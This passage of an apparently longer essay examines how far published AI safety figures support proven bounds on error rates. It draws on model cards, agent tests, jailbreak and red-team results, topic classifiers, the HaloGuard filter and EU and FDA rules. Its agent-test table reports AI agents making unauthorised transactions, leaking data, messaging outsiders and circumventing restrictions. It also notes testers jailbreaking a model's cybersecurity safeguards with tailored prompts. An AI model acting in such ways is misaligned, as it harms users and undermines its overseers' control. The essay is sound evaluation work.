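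Opus 4.8, the previous model in the same class, gave harmful help 2.54 percent of the time on average, 1.12 points less than Opus 5. In the card, Anthropic attributes the gap between Opus 5 and recent models mainly to illegal substances and disordered eating. But the rate for disordered eating rose by 0.81 points, and judging by the printed margins of error, that area supplied about 7 percent of the prompts, so it explains roughly 0.06 points of the overall rise. For the two areas together to explain most of the rise, illegal substances must have contributed at least half a point. If that area had a sixteenth of the prompts, its error rate rose by about eight points. The card gives no single-request rate for it. This inference would fail if the separate tests used different prompts from the overall one.

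The rates for single requests are also a poor guide to longer conversations, in which a simulated user pushes the model step by step. Opus 5 looks better on self-harm than on disordered eating in the first column, yet it handled 31 percent of the longer self-harm conversations inappropriately. The share fell to 10 percent with the system prompt of Anthropic's chat product. Anthropic grades each area's conversations by a different rubric and advises in the card against comparing scores across areas, so a single limit would mean something different in each area.

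### What the printed counts would support

Opus 5 declined all 300 harmful prompts in the election test. By the exact binomial bound, that is just enough for a 1 percent limit on the error rate, with a failure probability of 5 percent. The result would certify this category only if the prompts were a random sample of the harmful election requests that people send. Anthropic instead modelled them on patterns in real usage, which is sensible for a benchmark.

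The model evidently answered each prompt twice without the system prompt, once with step-by-step reasoning on and once with it off. Its refusal rate on the harmless election prompts suggests this, because the rate was 0.17 percent, or one in 600, and there were also 300 of those prompts. Answering twice doesn't double the evidence, because two answers to the same prompt will usually agree.

The problem is worse in the longer election conversations. Anthropic wrote 12 scenarios and ran each ten times. In the chat product, Opus 5 behaved appropriately in 91 percent of the 120 conversations, so it failed in about 11. If the conversations were independent, the exact upper bound on the failure rate would be 15 percent. If the scenario largely decides the outcome, there are closer to 12 independent observations than 120, and the bound would be 22 percent even with no failures in 12.

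For agents that control a computer, the card gives one refusal rate, 93.75 percent, for 112 harmful tasks in three areas: surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. The model therefore did not refuse seven tasks. If the areas are equal in size, each has about 37 tasks, and if all seven failures were in one area, its failure rate would be 19 percent. Even for an area with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 8 percent.

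Tests by attackers are even harder to turn into a bound. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Opus 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and it failed in all 150 attempts at each task. If the attempts were independent, that would be just enough to support a 2 percent limit on the attacker's success rate per attempt at a given task. But the limit would apply only to that attacker. Testers at another company, Trajectory Labs, completed one of the tasks in roughly 100 hours of work by tailoring their prompts to it.

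### OpenAI's results by kind of harm

OpenAI reports more of its results by category. Its card breaks down the main safety tests this way and reports six categories for users under 18. It also gives 95 percent confidence intervals for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) in biology, violence and cybersecurity.

A test of AI agents shows why the split by category matters. The agents used email, web browsers and sales software in situations designed to induce mistakes. A "confirmation policy", which users get by default, specifies when the agent should ask for approval before acting.

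| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, without policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leaked data | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Service disruption | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Weakened security | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
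| Circumvented restrictions | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy reduced Astra's overall rate only slightly, from 3.4 to 3.0 percent, but it cut unauthorised transactions by more than a third. Data leaks rose slightly, which may be noise, but the table has no counts or intervals to check this. The 4.3 percent figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to let the agent make payments, though it comes from deliberately difficult tasks.

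Sol's rate for circumventing restrictions, which rounds to 0.2 percent, implies at least 400 runs. If Astra had as many runs and they were independent, its rate of zero would support an upper limit of about 0.75 percent on its true rate for tasks of this kind. OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in a related set of tests does not show that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

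For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, against 59 percent for Sol. It doesn't give the number of requests. With 200, the exact upper bound on the failure rate would be 12.5 percent, and with 2,000 it would be 9.6 percent. The improvement over Sol would be convincing at either size. But the tests used previously collected attacks, so neither bound would apply to an attacker with new ones.

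OpenAI also says that it keeps monitoring its safety categories after launch and adjusts the safeguards. On that description, this is informal monitoring.

### Separate classifiers for biology and cybersecurity

Anthropic handles its most severe risk areas separately from the rest. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers for particular topics. According to the company's description, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, these are separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train another model). When they detect such a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead. A false alarm is therefore much less disruptive than it would be if it led to a refusal, so the operator can set a stricter threshold.

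Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. That is an overall rate, so if 1 percent of sessions were about biology, the classifiers could interrupt all of them with the average still under 5 percent.

Biologists seem to have had more than their share of false alarms. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce them, while still barring work that could also help an attacker, such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.1, released in September, was more capable in cybersecurity, and Anthropic chose a wider safety margin there, accepting that the classifiers would block some harmless requests. With a single threshold for all dangerous topics, the company could not have relaxed its biology safeguards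 without also relaxing those for cybersecurity.

Anthropic has also split cybersecurity into narrower categories. Opus 5 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but its classifiers block the same search in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need help. Access can also depend on the user. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two names refer to the same underlying model, and organisations can apply for the less restricted version through separate verification programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity. OpenAI similarly makes Astra refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

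All this is good evidence that a developer can run separate thresholds for a few severe areas in a very large service, but much weaker evidence about how many dangerous requests get through. A fall in the number of blocks can mean fewer false alarms, more misses or both. Anthropic's Opus 5 card charts the share of harmful cybersecurity requests that the classifiers catch, but only as an average across all kinds of attack.

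### HaloGuard

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a similar design in more detail. Two small models, free to download, check a user's prompt before a larger model answers it. The developers, at the company Astroware AI and an Indian university, wrote 29 policies on harmful content, divided them into 2,416 subcategories, and assigned each policy to one of four risk tiers. "Critical" policies, such as those on chemical weapons and child sexual abuse, leave little room for harmless prompts on the same subject, while "moderate" ones, such as those on drugs and fraud, leave a lot.

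The tiers mainly determine the mix of training examples. When the model runs, it assigns one of 75 labels, each with its own threshold. The developers set the thresholds for high-risk labels to catch more harm, and those for labels with many legitimate uses to avoid false alarms. The assigned label determines which threshold applies, so a weapons request mislabeled as chemistry homework is checked only against the homework threshold.

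The developers argue that fine subcategories make failures easier to locate, but they publish neither the thresholds nor an error rate for any policy. They could estimate some of these error rates from their own test set of 10,451 prompts. If 35 percent are harmful, as in the full data set, each harmful policy has about 126. If the classifier made no errors on those, its error rate for that policy could be bounded at 2.4 percent. Each harmful subcategory would have one or two prompts, far too few for a useful bound. Many prompts are also variants of one another. The developers sensibly keep all variants of an idea together when they split the data into training and test sets, but for a bound, each such family should count as roughly one example.

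On seven public benchmarks, the smaller model missed 9.5 percent of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3 percent of harmless ones. The developers then reviewed 1,420 cases in which a model disagreed with a benchmark's label, and decided that the benchmark was wrong in about half of them. This lowers the miss rate to 3.1 percent. The correction is one-sided, however. A harmful prompt that both the model and the benchmark call safe never comes up for review, so the true rate may be higher. (For the larger model, *HaloGuard 1.0* gives two conflicting miss rates, 7.7 and 9.6 percent.)

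The report does break its results down by language. These are for the smaller model:

| Languages | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% |
| Average | 23.9% | 1.9% |

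The average looks low because of how it weights the groups. The printed figures match an average over the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, a public benchmark. Ten of those languages are European, while only one is Indic (Hindi) and one Southeast Asian (Thai). If nine in ten of a service's harmless prompts were in Hindi and the rest in English, the model would wrongly flag about 64 percent of those prompts. The model's training data also included seven African languages, none of which appears in the table.

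Even the false-alarm rate for English depends heavily on the test. The same model wrongly flagged 22.1 percent of harmless English prompts on this test and 4.3 percent on the other benchmarks. An organisation that installs the model should therefore measure false alarms on its own traffic, separately for each language, before relying on either number.

### What the rules ask for

European and American rules ask for several of the same figures, but none of the three below asks for a proven bound.

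| Rule | Overall figures | Figures by category | Proven bound | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Required | By language, for the largest platforms | No | Regular reports |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Required | For particular groups of people | No | Required |
| US Food and Drug Administration, draft guidance on AI in medical devices | Recommended | Recommended for groups of patients | No | Recommended |

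Article 15 of the Digital Services Act has applied to most online services since February 2024, with an exemption for small companies. At least once a year, a service that moderates content automatically must publish indicators of its systems' accuracy and possible rate of error. Under Article 42, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language. Since July 2025, services have had to collect their data using common templates.

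The Act does not define accuracy, so a platform with a filter like the one Wei and colleagues built could publish the filter's high overall accuracy and leave out how many toxic comments it missed. Neither article requires accuracy by type of harm, so good results on spam can hide poor results on threats.

A large platform could easily report a stronger measure of wrongful removals than an indicator. The EU has 24 official languages. If reviewers checked 306 random removals in each, or 7,344 in total, and found no mistakes, the platform could certify that in every language at most 2 percent of removals were wrong, with a 5 percent failure probability for the whole claim. A similar bound on missed content would take many more reviews. If 1 percent of posts break the rules, reviewers would have to check about 730,000 random posts across the 24 languages to find 306 violations in each.

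The AI Act's accuracy rules cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers must state that level and the metrics they used in the instructions. The technical documentation must also give the accuracy for the particular groups of people on whom the system will be used. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties were to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026 and to AI built into regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

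The Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that makers of AI-enabled devices test them on patient groups defined by characteristics such as age, sex and race, and report confidence intervals with the results. The guidance is not binding, but it comes closest to recommending a bound for each category. By the exact bound, a device that makes no errors on 59 randomly chosen patients from a group would qualify for a 5 percent limit on its error rate in that group, at 95 percent confidence. The draft also encourages makers to plan how they will detect a fall in performance after launch. It doesn't prescribe a method, so they could use either a weekly dashboard or a betting test for each patient group.
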